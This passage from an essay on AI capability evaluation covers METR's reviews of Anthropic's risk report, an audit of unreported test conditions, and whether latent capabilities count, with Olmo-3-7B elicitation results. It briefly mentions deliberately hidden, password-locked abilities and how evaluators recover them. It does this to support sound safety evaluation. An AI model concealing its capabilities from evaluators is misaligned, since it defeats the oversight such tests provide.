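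Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages from it but did neither.

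An argument that risk is low because a model lacks a capability depends on how well evaluators elicited the model's capabilities. An overlooked capability removes most of the support for that conclusion, whereas strong safeguards, if they were the main reason for thinking the risk low, would still apply. The conclusion also loses its support when a more capable model arrives or someone finds a much better way to use the old one.

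In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed a different part of the same document, this time with extensive access to unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Two evaluators can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has reached a given level of capability. Some of that disagreement may be about where the level lies. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automating AI research since its previous risk report.

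### The conditions that research papers leave out

Academic papers influence what doctors, lawyers and officials believe AI can do, but many papers don't report their test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated language models. The papers covered medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning.

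| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Abstracts that state conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |
| Full papers that give the date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Full papers on reasoning models that disclose whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Abstracts on reasoning models that disclose this | 2.2% |

The first figure is an estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 47.3 to 57.9 percent. The odds that an abstract makes a general claim of this kind also rose by 23 percent with each year of publication.

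The auditors also compared the models in the papers with the best public model at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. In 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so the auditors had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller there because researchers who record their dates take more care to use recent models, or because the estimated dates for other papers are too late on average, which would exaggerate their gap. Either way, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one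 available.

Several small omissions could add up to a large underestimate of a system's capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, each reduced performance to 90 percent of what it could be, only 39 percent would remain. They admit that the calculation is simplified, since a good scaffold may partly make up for the lack of something else.

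Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers write in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. The result may be accurate for that model under those conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies they audited with stronger models, so their audit shows that researchers claim more than they tested but doesn't show that the claims are false.

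One proposal is a checklist of 13 items for papers to report. Journals would enforce the checklist, and funders would make it a condition of grants. According to Ryan, Anthropic similarly recommends that developers document the configuration of their tests and report statistical uncertainty.

### Should latent capabilities count?

Evaluators could count latent capabilities as possessed, exclude them, or report each capability only with the conditions and resources needed to bring it out.

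Counting latent capabilities makes most sense when a decision is hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and strangers can try prompts and training methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. If a short prompt or an afternoon of fine-tuning would bring out a dangerous ability, the harm to victims is the same whether or not the original model "really" had it. Underestimating a model may make a weapon widely available, which is much worse than the delay to a useful product that overestimating it may cause.

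One objection is that nobody could ever show that a model is *unable* to do something. A fifty-first prompt might work after fifty have failed, and a language model run in a suitable loop can in principle compute anything computable, so if every change in conditions is allowed, every model is able to do everything.

The objection succeeds against a rule without limits, but not against one like METR's. An evaluator can show that a model doesn't succeed within a stated budget, though doing so may take many attempts. Suppose a misuser can make 1,000 attempts at a task. To be 95 percent confident that this person would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator has to see about 58,000 independent attempts all fail, and the result covers only that task under one prompt.

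No such calculation covers prompts that nobody has thought of, because the prompts an evaluator tries aren't a random sample of all possible ones. But the evaluator can strengthen a negative result by checking that the same team, using the same methods, recovers abilities that someone has deliberately hidden in similar models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords. If the team finds the planted abilities but still can't elicit the dangerous one, its failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks that ability. A negative result is also stronger when the model fails at far easier tasks of the same kind, because a different prompt is then less likely to get it to do the hard ones. METR relied on this when it suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.

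Sociologists face a similar problem when they infer that something is unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly. Life outcomes may be unpredictable, but the sample may also have been too small, or the data may have left out something important. Researchers have to rule out these other explanations before concluding that life outcomes can't be predicted, just as an evaluator has to rule out a bad prompt before concluding that a model lacks a capability.

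Refusing to count latent capabilities keeps descriptions of AI systems honest in a different way. The bookkeeper with forty-digit sums pays for a product that exists now. If its seller may count whatever the model would do with a better prompt, a thousand attempts and an outside checker, the bookkeeper learns nothing from being told that the model "can" do the sums. A strict rule also prevents the model from getting all the credit when the evaluator has supplied the method, since the result is then partly the evaluator's achievement.

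A model's test results always depend partly on how it is tested. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. An evaluator who counts only what a model does under ordinary testing has to decide which setup is ordinary, and another laboratory may decide differently. The evaluator can settle this for a published product by testing it exactly as customers receive it, but there is no such standard for a set of weights that people will use in thousands of different ways.

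Reporting the conditions avoids having to choose one set of conditions for everybody. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why a score can't support a broad claim by itself:

measurement and assumptions → conclusion

Even concluding that a model will do equally well on new questions of the same kind requires some assumptions. It is enough to assume that the test questions are independent of the model, randomly sampled from the questions at issue, and sufficiently numerous. Concluding that a model can do mathematics requires much more, including a reason to think that the test represents mathematics. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend first stating the intended conclusion, then giving the assumptions it requires and the evidence for each, and finally narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

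This approach has practical weaknesses. A regulator has to either permit or forbid a release, and a list of conditions doesn't settle which. A company can also publish only the rows of a table that suit its case. Readers forget conditions, as the audit suggests, so a careful methods section may not help much if the claim in the abstract is general. Effort is also hard to measure, since a prompt may take weeks to find, but the next person who reads it can use it immediately.

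Still, a report that includes the test conditions can be useful to people who hold either of the other views. A safety officer can look for the highest success rate achievable with an attacker's resources, while an office manager can look at the row that matches the staff's software. Neither could get that information from a report that contained only the verdict "capable" or "not capable".

### One base model, six results

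Carro and colleagues list what an evaluation should record about the system, including its version, whether anyone has fine-tuned it, how testers accessed it, and its settings, tools and computing budget. To attribute a success correctly, a reader also needs to know where the procedure came from and what training the testers added.

Wang and colleagues' results with the base model Olmo-3-7B are detailed enough to fill in such a form. In every row, the task is to solve MATH-500's competition-style problems without tools.

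| Row | Success rate | Attempts | Prompt | Source of the procedure | Training added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1 | Problem only | Model | None | One answer |
| 2 | 78% | 1 | Problem and a fixed two-token opening | Model | None | One longer answer, after a search for the opening |
| 3 | About 78% | 9, with a vote | Problem only | Model | None | 6.7 times as many tokens as row 2 |
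| 4 | 94% | Best of 16 | Problem only | Model | None | 16 answers and an answer key |
| 5 | 78% | 1 | Problem and the start of a trained model's answer | Partly the trained model | None to this model | A second model |
| 6 | 75% | 1 | Problem only | Retrained model | Reinforcement learning | A training run |

An evaluator who does not count latent capabilities would report only row 1, where Olmo solves fewer than half of the problems. That is the right figure for someone who has just downloaded the model and typed in a question.

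Row 2 justifies a much more favourable verdict on the same weights, because a fixed opening can't contain the solutions. Wang and colleagues sampled 9,600 answers to choose the opening (16 answers to each of 30 problems, for each of 20 openings), but anyone who has read their paper can now type it without repeating that search.

A user who doesn't know the opening can get about the same accuracy by using the vote in row 3. The vote needs no answer key, so a homework website could use it if it were willing to pay for the extra computing.

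Row 4 has the highest score but is of no use to that website, which wouldn't need the model if it had an answer key. If the task were to write a program that passes a set of tests, Row 4 might be the most important row on the form. A safety evaluator would look at it first whenever an attacker could easily check the results.

The success rate in row 5 is almost identical to row 2's, but it supports a weaker claim because the trained model may have chosen the method in the part of the answer it wrote.

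On Harding and Sharadin's account, the result in row 6 is about a different model. A developer can learn from it that reinforcement learning works well on Olmo, but it is only indirect evidence of what Olmo could do before that training.

The form still lacks the share of problems the model gets right every time, which is the figure that matters most to someone who wants to rely on it. Rows 1 and 4 set a limit on that share. With the problem alone as its prompt, Olmo can't be consistently right on more than about 42 percent of the problems, or its average would be higher. Yet it solves 94 percent of them at least once in 16 attempts, so there must be more than half that it sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong.
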